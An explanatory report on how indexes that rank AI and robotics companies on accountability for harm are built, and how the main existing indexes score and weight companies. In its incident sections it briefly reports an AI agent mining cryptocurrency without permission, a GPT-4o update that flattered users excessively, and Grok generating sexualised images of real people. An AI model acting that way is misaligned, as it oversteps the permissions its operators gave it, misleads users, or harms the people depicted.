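# Scoring AI and Robotics Companies on Accountability for Harm: How Composite Indexes Are Built, Tested and Compared

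## What a harm-accountability index is

A harm-accountability index is a published comparison of companies by how they deal with the harm their products cause. Harm accountability is the extent to which a company prevents, discloses, investigates and remedies that harm, and answers for it to people who can impose consequences. Researchers build an index by breaking this idea into many small questions, answering each from evidence about the company, converting the answers to numbers and combining them into a score. This report covers AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that make or operate robots, from robotaxis to humanoids.

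Several groups publish indexes on related subjects, such as AI companies' transparency, safety practices or respect for users' rights. As of December 2026, no established index appears to score AI and robotics companies together on accountability for harm. Anyone building one has to borrow methods from the related indexes and keep track of how what they measure differs from accountability for harm.

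### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, professional association or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower and suits measurement better than the loose everyday use of the word, which is often a synonym for good conduct.

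Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. The operator is accountable to a regulator if it must hand over its crash data and the regulator can ask for more and suspend its permit. Posting a statement on its website gives the public information, but doesn't make the operator answer to anyone in particular.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some thought it enough for the actor to report, justify itself and take part in a debate. Bovens sided with those who require the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility, even if unused, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at getting people redress. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence.

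Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so some of his scheme needs adapting to companies. His discussion of the "problem of many hands" applies easily to both. Outsiders can rarely tell who inside a large organisation contributed what to a bad outcome, and one way round this is to hold the organisation itself to account, as an index of companies does. With AI, though, the contributors often belong to different firms. One firm trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third puts the product in a vehicle. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore want accountability for AI to centre on infrastructure and supply chains, with more monitoring of outcomes.

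In the same article, he objects to broad definitions that fold transparency, responsiveness and other virtues into accountability, partly because the elements "cannot be measured along the same scale". His objection applies to a harm-accountability index, because the definition above is fairly broad and the index adds scores for prevention and compensation to scores for answerability in his strict sense. The best reply is probably that the total is openly a value judgement and that readers can still see the component scores, but this works only if the publisher prints those scores and people look at them.

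### Harm and risk, safety, transparency, liability

Harm has already happened to someone, while risk is the chance that it will. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades the two separately. Its panel of experts graded nine AI developers. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received an F for Risk Assessment and a C- for Current Harms, while Elon Musk's xAI received a D- for Risk Assessment and an F for Current Harms. Even in this index the two are not completely separate, because the panel flagged the industry's turn to military work as an "emerging current harm risk".

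Accountability mainly concerns harm that has already happened, since an actor gives its account after the fact. But Bovens adds that actors who expect a bad judgement tend to adjust their conduct beforehand, which is a reason to keep prevention in the definition. An index has many reported incidents of harm to draw on. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly survey of the field. Some of that rise may come from better reporting.

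A product's safety depends on how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly. One company might sell a fairly safe robot but give the few people it injures no way to complain. A competitor might have more accidents but investigate every one and pay for the damage, doing more for the people it harms even though its product is less safe. A harm-accountability index overlaps with a safety index where it scores prevention, but it also scores how companies respond after someone is hurt, which a safety index mostly does not.

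Transparency means publishing information. It is a precondition of accountability, but a company can publish a great deal without any forum examining it. Scoring companies on what they publish also causes a measurement problem, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used 30 yes-or-no questions to score 16 companies on promises about AI safety, security and trust, relying only on what the companies themselves had published. A zero meant that the search had found no adequate document, so a company could have kept its promise, said nothing and scored zero. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), which firms have security reasons not to discuss. Relying on published information can also make a company's score too high through disclosure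 bias, the error that arises when a company scores well for publishing more rather than for behaving better.

Legal liability is the narrowest of these ideas. Bovens lists courts as one of at least five kinds of forum, along with political, administrative, professional and social ones. He calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge against detailed written standards. But liability and accountability don't always go together. A company can settle a claim confidentially and pay in full without ever explaining what went wrong, while one that wins its case in court can still owe a regulator an explanation.

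### The parts of a score

A composite index is a single score, or a set of scores, that researchers compute from many indicators. Such indexes are standard in the social sciences but were rare in AI, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). The best-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries.

An indicator is one question about a company that a rater answers from evidence and scores. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology firms on their users' rights, drafted six such questions on remedy for harm from generative AI services in its *Call for Feedback* (2023). The first five are whether the company discloses a channel for complaints that it has violated someone's rights, its procedures for providing remedy, its time limits, the number of complaints it has received, and evidence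 that it is providing remedy. The sixth is whether a service that runs on another firm's model will take a complaint to that firm on the user's behalf. Raters give full credit, partial credit or "no disclosure found". A company could earn credit on the first three questions with a well-drafted policy, even if it had not yet helped anyone.

A subdimension is a group of indicators that measure one part of harm accountability. The example below has five subdimensions, and its companies, scores and weights are invented. Company A is an AI lab, Company B operates robotaxis and Company C makes humanoid robots.

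| Subdimension (invented example) | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Incident disclosure | 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation and correction | 20% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Remedy for people harmed | 25% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Answerability to outsiders | 15% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each score runs from 0 to 4, and each point on the scale has an anchor, which is a written description of what a company must have done to earn that score. For remedy, the anchor for 0 might read "people harmed have no way to claim anything", and the anchor for 4 might require a working claims process plus evidence that people received what the company owed them. Without anchors, two raters could score the same facts 2 and 3, and nobody could tell which rater was wrong.

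A weight is the share of the total score that goes to an indicator or subdimension. To get the invented Company A's total, multiply each of its scores by the weight and add the results:

0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0 + 0.60 = 2.80

The highest possible total is 4, so Company A's total of 2.80 gives it a score of 70 out of 100 (2.80 / 4 = 0.70).

Company A earns a respectable 70 out of 100 even though it offers nothing to the people it harms. Full marks on prevention, incident disclosure and answerability bring in 55 points, and a 3 out of 4 on investigation brings in 15 of a possible 20. Remedy carries the largest weight of the five subdimensions, and Company A earns none of its 25 points. A weighted average always allows high scores on some subdimensions to offset a low score on another, which is called compensation. The total is a correct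 measure of the credit Company A earned, but someone injured by its product would want to look at the remedy score in the fourth row.

### From digital rights to AI companies

Scoring technology firms this way goes back about a decade. In November 2015 Ranking Digital Rights (2015) published its first Corporate Accountability Index, which covered eight internet and eight telecommunications companies with 31 indicators on commitment, freedom of expression and privacy. The top score was 65 percent, only six companies reached 50 percent, and nearly half fell below 25 percent. Despite the title, the group scored what companies disclosed about their policies and practices. It said it did not track whether companies carried out those policies and left that work to other investigators.

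According to *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had published seven editions by the time it became an independent initiative in 2026, and researchers and activists in more than 40 countries had adapted its method. The 2025 edition covered 43 digital services, and a June 2026 edition covered 12 telecommunications companies.

Indexes of AI companies began in 2023, when Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, scored ten developers on 100 indicators of transparency. They cited the Ranking Digital Rights index as a model. The highest score was 54 points and the average was 37. No developer provided a mechanism for users to seek redress for harm. The 2025 edition covered 13 developers. Ranking Digital Rights drafted its own generative AI questions in 2023 and planned a scorecard for that autumn, but in its 2026 announcement it still described a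 generative AI programme as a future project. The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2024) and nine by the summer of 2026.

Robotics has no equivalent. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) describes the closest thing, a set of rankings of self-driving vehicle companies and delivery robot firms that the research firm Autnmy AI launched in June 2026. An algorithm scores six factors from 0 to 100. Autonomous operations, scale and revenue make up 70 percent of the total, and safety transparency, partnerships and manufacturing make up the other 30. The rankings measure commercial progress, so a company could do very well in them without compensating anyone its vehicles had hurt. A broader ranking of America's largest companies may add a question in 2027 about whether they have a responsible AI policy for preventing harm, according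 to the consultation form *Responsible AI Data Points* (2026). The answers would come entirely from public disclosures, so that question too would cover only stated policies.

### Who uses the scores

The publisher of an index can pass judgement on a company but usually cannot make it do anything. For this reason, Bovens doubted that benchmarks posted online amount to full accountability. But he also observed that consequences need not come from the body that passes judgement. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. If an index works at all, it works in a similar way, so its effect depends heavily on who acts on it.

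Journalists readily report such grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the institute's summer grades within days. The institute seeks this publicity because its stated aim is to create reputational pressure.

The best-documented use of these indexes is by investors. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which scores 200 technology companies on digital inclusion, supplies its data to an investor coalition that presses such companies on ethical AI. According to the Alliance's progress report, *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025), the coalition has 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion under management. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 of the 44 companies they approached published AI principles for the first time, and some acknowledged that the coalition had prompted or hastened the decision. It is hard to say how much credit the coalition deserves,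 because principles were spreading anyway, from 33 of the Alliance's companies in 2021 to 71 in 2024, and the largest American cloud providers mostly avoided talking to it. The Alliance also concedes that there is still little detail on how companies apply their principles.

The evidence on corporate buyers of AI is mostly advice to them. In a procurement guide, Nemko Digital recommends that buyers check suppliers' standing in the Transparency Index every year, but warns that the index measures disclosure and that buyers should run their own safety tests. It is unclear whether many buyers follow this advice. Legislators are also an intended audience. Bommasani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both address recommendations to policymakers, but this does not show that any lawmaker has relied on a score.

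At least some of the companies pay attention to their scores. When the Stanford team notified ten developers of their scores before publication in 2023, all ten replied and eight contested some of their scores. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey so that they can add to the public evidence, and five of the nine it graded in 2026 completed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, Axios reported.

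## The published indexes of AI companies

Four groups have each rated nine or more AI companies using a documented method. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores what developers tell the public about their main models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, rates companies' written policies for handling catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House.

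| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI ratings, 2025 | White House commitments study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices | Public disclosure about main models | Written policies on catastrophic risk | Public evidence of kept promises |
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Indicators | 37 | 100 | 65 | 30 |
| Evidence | Company documents, press, benchmarks, a survey | Reports from 7 companies, the team's own search for 6 | The policies alone | Companies' own publications alone |
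| Scorers | Seven outside experts | Two team members per indicator | Two researchers, then two checkers | The researchers |
| Total | Average of six domain scores | One point per indicator | Weighted criteria in four equal dimensions | Percentage score |
| Highest | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% |
| Middle | Median 0.88 | Mean 40.69 | Median 18% | Mean 52% |

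The measures differ so much that OpenAI's 83 percent in one column is not evidence of a better result than Anthropic's 34 percent in another.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute started this index in 2024 and now publishes it twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. The index's stated aim is to assess how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy advanced AI. This aim is broad, so the 37 indicators are mixed.

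The institute sorts the indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and whether outsiders can run or review those tests. Current Harms (nine) combines four sets of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour, with indicators on privacy, watermarking, tampering with safeguards, military work and past incidents. Safety Frameworks (four) covers companies' written risk policies, and Existential Safety (four) covers their plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Information Sharing (ten) covers technical disclosure, incident reporting, voluntary pledges and lobbying.

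The sixth domain, Governance and Accountability, has four indicators, but none of them concerns members of the public who get hurt. Three concern whistleblowers and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure.

To choose companies, the institute started from a public leaderboard of model quality as it stood on April 11, 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continuing research.

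Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and added answers from the five companies that returned a 35-question survey. They set out the evidence for each domain in a grading sheet, with notes on the relevant Chinese, European and American rules. The notes on China are meant to keep reviewers from judging Chinese firms by the American habit of publishing voluntary commitments. The institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it, and concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

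Seven experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F) and averaged them to get a domain score. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

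| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
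| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Six of the nine companies fail Existential Safety, the weakest domain. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their systems came close to agreed danger thresholds.

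Some of the score differences are tiny, such as Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, but one passage in the institute's report mistakenly gives the company a C+.

The advantage of leaving the weights to experts is that a reviewer can heavily mark down a company that has done something appalling, even if it falls under only one indicator of nine. The disadvantage is that readers cannot reconstruct the grades. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a C might mean that everyone thought a company mediocre, or that one reviewer gave it an A and another an F.

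A few of the indicators are also odd measures of safety. One of the ten indicators on information sharing records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Another records whether it has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. A company could be entirely open about its products and still disagree with the letter.

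### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks. Since 2023 a team of academics, now from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, has scored how much developers disclose about these models. The third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the tests the developer ran before release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, which uses the developer forbids and how it monitors problems. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

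The points are for disclosure alone. One indicator covers how much water the developer used in the final training run, and a company that reported using an enormous amount would earn the same point as one that reported using very little. For some indicators, a company can earn the point without having the information if it names the supplier that does.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. The team thought six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, were too important to leave out, so it searched public documents with some help from an AI agent and wrote their reports itself. The other ten companies got no score. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

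Two team members scored every indicator independently and settled their differences by discussion. They then sent the draft scores to the companies, many of which disputed them or published more information. This stage raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, roughly a quarter of the final average of 40.69. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. As the team acknowledges, the index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index itself. That need not be a flaw if the main purpose is to get information published, but it makes the totals harder to interpret as a measure of companies' ordinary habits.

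IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs came next, and the three averaged 78. They sell mainly to businesses, which may want more documentation than consumers do. Seven better-known developers averaged 36: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with Midjourney and xAI scoring 14 each. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high rank.

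The companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, and Midjourney and Mistral got none. The companies averaged 17.8 out of 36 for disclosing what happens after release.

The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues present as a decline in transparency. Some of the fall certainly reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. But the team also kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several of the old ones stricter. It scored a different set of companies, and fewer of them co-operated than in 2024. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and Amazon only two, but it is hard to say how much of each change comes from the companies and how much from the revised indicators.

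### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. These policies set out which catastrophic risks a company watches for, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies that kept the promise.

Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), never published a framework. They have no score, so the ranking omits the companies that broke the promise. Cohere, an enterprise AI developer that did publish a framework, came last with 8 percent.

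The 65 criteria adapt established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each has a checklist. For example, one criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The scorer then picks one of seven points on a scale:

- 0% if the framework does not mention the matter
- 10% for a bare acknowledgement
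- 25% for a partial treatment with few details
- 50% for a structured approach with important gaps
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90% for comprehensive detail
- 100% for an exemplary treatment

Vague wording lowers a score, so a company that writes "we may consider" a measure earns fewer points than one that writes "we will" take it. The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be and combined them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can challenge these ratings more easily than those of the other three indexes.

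| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
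| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

These scores look very poor, partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from their accidents. Stelling and colleagues allowed for this by also comparing the companies with each other. They took the best score that any company had earned on each criterion and calculated the total for an imaginary company that matched all of them. That company would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so the typical company could improve a great deal just by copying its competitors. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent.

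Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are open to disclosure bias because they are based on what companies have written. For instance, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The criteria also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company could earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows very little about AI.

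There is still a case for scoring promises, because precise wording gives a regulator something to enforce. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a breach.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, write its framework and then ranked the company third. One of the Transparency Index's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Both groups disclose these ties.

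SaferAI updates its ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a July 2025 round that also had 65 criteria, and the Future of Life Institute dates the most recent update to July 2026. The percentages in the table predate that update. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its 34 percent in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of theirs in April, so the table is best read as a record of late 2025.

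The institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, but the institute's own reviewers do the grading. If both organizations rate Anthropic's framework best, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Promises to the White House

Companies scored much higher on Wang and colleagues' 30 yes-or-no questions. The 16 companies averaged 52 percent, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, lowered by the 11 zeros given for missing documents.

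Scores were probably higher than SaferAI's because the test was easier to pass. A yes-or-no question gives full credit to any document that meets the minimum requirement, while a short passage with little detail in a safety framework earns 10 or 25 percent on SaferAI's scale. The promises were also less demanding than the nuclear industry's standards. A company that did well in the study had published evidence of doing roughly what it had promised, but the companies had chosen what to promise.

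### Smaller trackers and neighbouring indexes

AI Lab Watch is a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores how well the leading developers work to avert catastrophic risks. It scores research and other conduct as well as written policies, which changes the ranking. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while their own ratings put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written commitments. The site was last up to date in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of companies' safety research, with additions, as evidence in the Existential Safety domain.

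SaferAI's work seems to be the only scored tracker of the Seoul commitments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared the published policies without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features that recur across them, including conditions for halting development and oversight by people inside and outside the company. The AI Safety Index also has an indicator for the commitments. Seven of the nine companies it covers had signed them, and five of those seven had published a framework.

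Other assessments are one-offs. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment by the University of California, Berkeley, of risk management at several large developers. In September 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, summarized what companies themselves had reported about their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme.

The older indexes from Ranking Digital Rights and the World Benchmarking Alliance cover technology companies in general. They include large firms that also build AI, but they were not designed to score developers on the harm their AI models cause. Both groups have more experience repeating an index than anyone who rates AI developers.

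### How much of each total concerns conduct after harm

Only the AI Safety Index has an indicator for how companies respond after their AI has allegedly hurt someone. The institute didn't add this indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, until the summer of 2026. It is one of the nine indicators in Current Harms. For each company, staff list serious incidents that the press, courts or researchers have reported, along with what the company did next.

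OpenAI's entry covers a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Employees had reportedly urged the company to warn the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but it only banned the account. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive apologised and the company relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. DeepSeek's entry describes a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, that anyone could open. DeepSeek never replied to the researchers who found the database, but closed it about half an hour after they contacted the company.

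A harm-accountability index needs this kind of evidence, but the sheet does not break a response down into disclosure, investigation, correction and remedy, so reviewers have no common way to compare companies' responses. The sheet barely mentions payment to the people harmed. The closest it comes is a line in Google's entry about the settlement of five lawsuits over companion chatbots made by Character.AI, and the entry does not give the terms.

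A second indicator, in Information Sharing, covers how companies report serious incidents to governments, other companies and the public. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic had procedures for reporting under Californian and European law. For the three Chinese companies, the sheet describes their legal duties to report unlawful content but gives no examples of reports they had made, so reviewers had to grade them on the laws that apply to them.

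The institute sets no weights within a domain, so these two indicators' share of the total is unknown. If reviewers had weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the first would make up 1.9 percent of the total (one ninth of one sixth) and the second 1.7 percent (one tenth of one sixth), or about 3.5 percent together.

The reviewers probably gave incidents more weight than that. xAI and Google DeepMind had identical average scores on three of the four benchmark sets in Current Harms, and xAI did better on the fourth. Yet Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F. Watermarking may explain some of the gap, since Google is strong there and the institute found none at xAI. But in their published comments on xAI, the reviewers focused on its Grok chatbot, which produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale.

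In most of their comments on incidents, however, the reviewers discuss the harm and say little about how the company dealt with it. They did credit Alibaba with properly addressing an AI agent that had started mining cryptocurrency without permission. The grading scale for the domain, which runs from "no meaningful safety failures" at A to "widespread failures" at F, does not mention a company's response. A reviewer could follow it faithfully and still give no credit to a company that had investigated every incident and compensated every victim.

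| Index | Indicators on conduct after harm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Incidents and response; incident reporting | About 3.5%, if indicators in a domain count equally |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure of security incidents; disclosure of misuse incidents | 2% |
| SaferAI ratings | Incident response plans | One criterion of 65 |
| White House commitments study | None apparent | None apparent |

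Two indicators in the Transparency Index cover whether a developer discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. Earlier editions also had an indicator on redress, which no developer satisfied in 2023. For the 2025 edition, the team dropped that indicator and replaced those on whether developers justify their enforcement decisions and let users appeal. It had decided to concentrate on information that companies might realistically disclose. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, but it means a developer can no longer lose a point for offering no redress.

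SaferAI's criterion on incidents rewards planning. NVIDIA scored 75 percent on it for a commitment to regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10 percent or less. These scores don't show how the companies behaved after a real accident. The White House promises mostly concerned how companies test, secure and describe their systems, so Wang and colleagues had little reason to ask about people already harmed.

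In the invented example of Companies A, B and C, the subdimensions for incident disclosure, investigation and correction, and remedy together carry 65 percent of the weight. No published index of AI companies gives them nearly that much weight, so anyone who wants to score them will have to write most of the indicators from scratch. The best starting point for remedy is probably the six questions that Ranking Digital Rights drafted in 2023.

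## Deciding what counts as accountability for harm

Before writing any indicators, the people building an index have to decide which parts of a company's conduct to score. It is better to start from duties that governments and international bodies have already set out, because a company that scored badly could fairly call a list of the builders' own concerns arbitrary. Those duties have gaps, so the builders still have to use some judgement, but a company that objects to the list also has to dispute standards that the builders didn't set.

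### From duties to subdimensions

The invented example has five subdimensions: prevention, incident disclosure, investigation and correction, remedy, and answerability to outsiders. No single set of duties covers all five.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, come closest to defining accountability for harm. They set out what companies should do about harm to people, though they are not binding law. Under Principle 15, a company needs a policy commitment, a process for identifying and preventing harm, and a process for remedying harm that it causes or contributes to. The commentary separates potential harm, which companies should prevent or reduce, from actual harm, which they should remedy. This distinction is the basis for making prevention and remedy separate subdimensions.

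Answerability comes from Principle 21, under which companies should be prepared to explain how they deal with harm, particularly when the people affected raise concerns, and should give enough information for others to judge the response. The policy commitment has no subdimension of its own because it protects people only once the company acts on it.

The principles cover individual accidents in less detail. States have a duty to "prevent, investigate, punish and redress" abuses by businesses, as a 2017 United Nations report on remedy notes, but none of the principles for companies deals specifically with investigating an accident or reporting it by a deadline.

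Newer rules set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and the Future of Life Institute summarises three of them for its reviewers. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

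The state laws apply to only four kinds of event: a breach of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A chatbot encouraging one user to harm himself would probably not qualify. An index of everyday harm therefore has to cover more incidents than these laws do, and assess what companies tell the public as well as officials.

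The standard for investigation and correction comes mostly from product safety. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has to notify owners and repair the cars for free. It also has to tell the regulator how many it has repaired, so the regulator can see when few owners respond to a recall. Signatories of the European code have to include a root cause analysis and any corrective action in their incident reports. An AI company can recall a product much faster than a carmaker. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users too much.

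The table sets out the five subdimensions, each with an invented indicator.

| Subdimension (invented example) | Includes | Excludes | One indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Tests, safeguards and monitoring for products in use | Plans for future systems; bare policy statements | Does the company test whether human supervisors can step in quickly enough? |
| Incident disclosure | Reports on specific incidents to officials, the public and people affected | General technical openness, such as publishing energy use | Does the company publish the date, severity and cause of each serious incident? |
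| Investigation and correction | Finding the cause; recalls, rollbacks and other fixes | Payments to people already hurt | Did the company fix every product that had the same fault? |
| Remedy for people harmed | Compensation, restoring what people lost, medical or psychological care, apologies | Fines; ordinary customer support | Can an injured person claim compensation and get a decision by a stated deadline? |
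| Answerability to outsiders | Answering regulators, courts, auditors and researchers; protecting whistleblowers | Publishing unprompted; backing particular policies | Does the company reply within a stated time when an outsider reports a problem? |

Prevention needs to cover more than the AI model. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and found six routes to harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse by users, and attacks on the system. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", the unintended bad effects of using a system in a particular setting. Hoffmann warns that measures aimed only at the model could miss integration harm and failures of oversight. For example, a robotaxi operator might have excellent driving software and still hurt people because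 its remote staff react too slowly.

The indicator for correction covers every product because companies sometimes fix only the one in the news. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

Remedy is the hardest to keep separate. International standards recognise several forms of it, including compensation, rehabilitation, apologies and guarantees that the harm will not recur. Such guarantees overlap with correction, so the invented index counts them under correction to avoid crediting the same software fix twice.

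Fines don't count as remedy either. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Civil penalties go to the state, so the verdict was a consequence for Meta but did not in itself compensate any child.

The exclusion of customer support follows a rule in the AI Pluralism Index, which scores how much the people affected by AI can influence it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani gives no credit for a complaints channel that looks like generic support, with no service standards or route of appeal.

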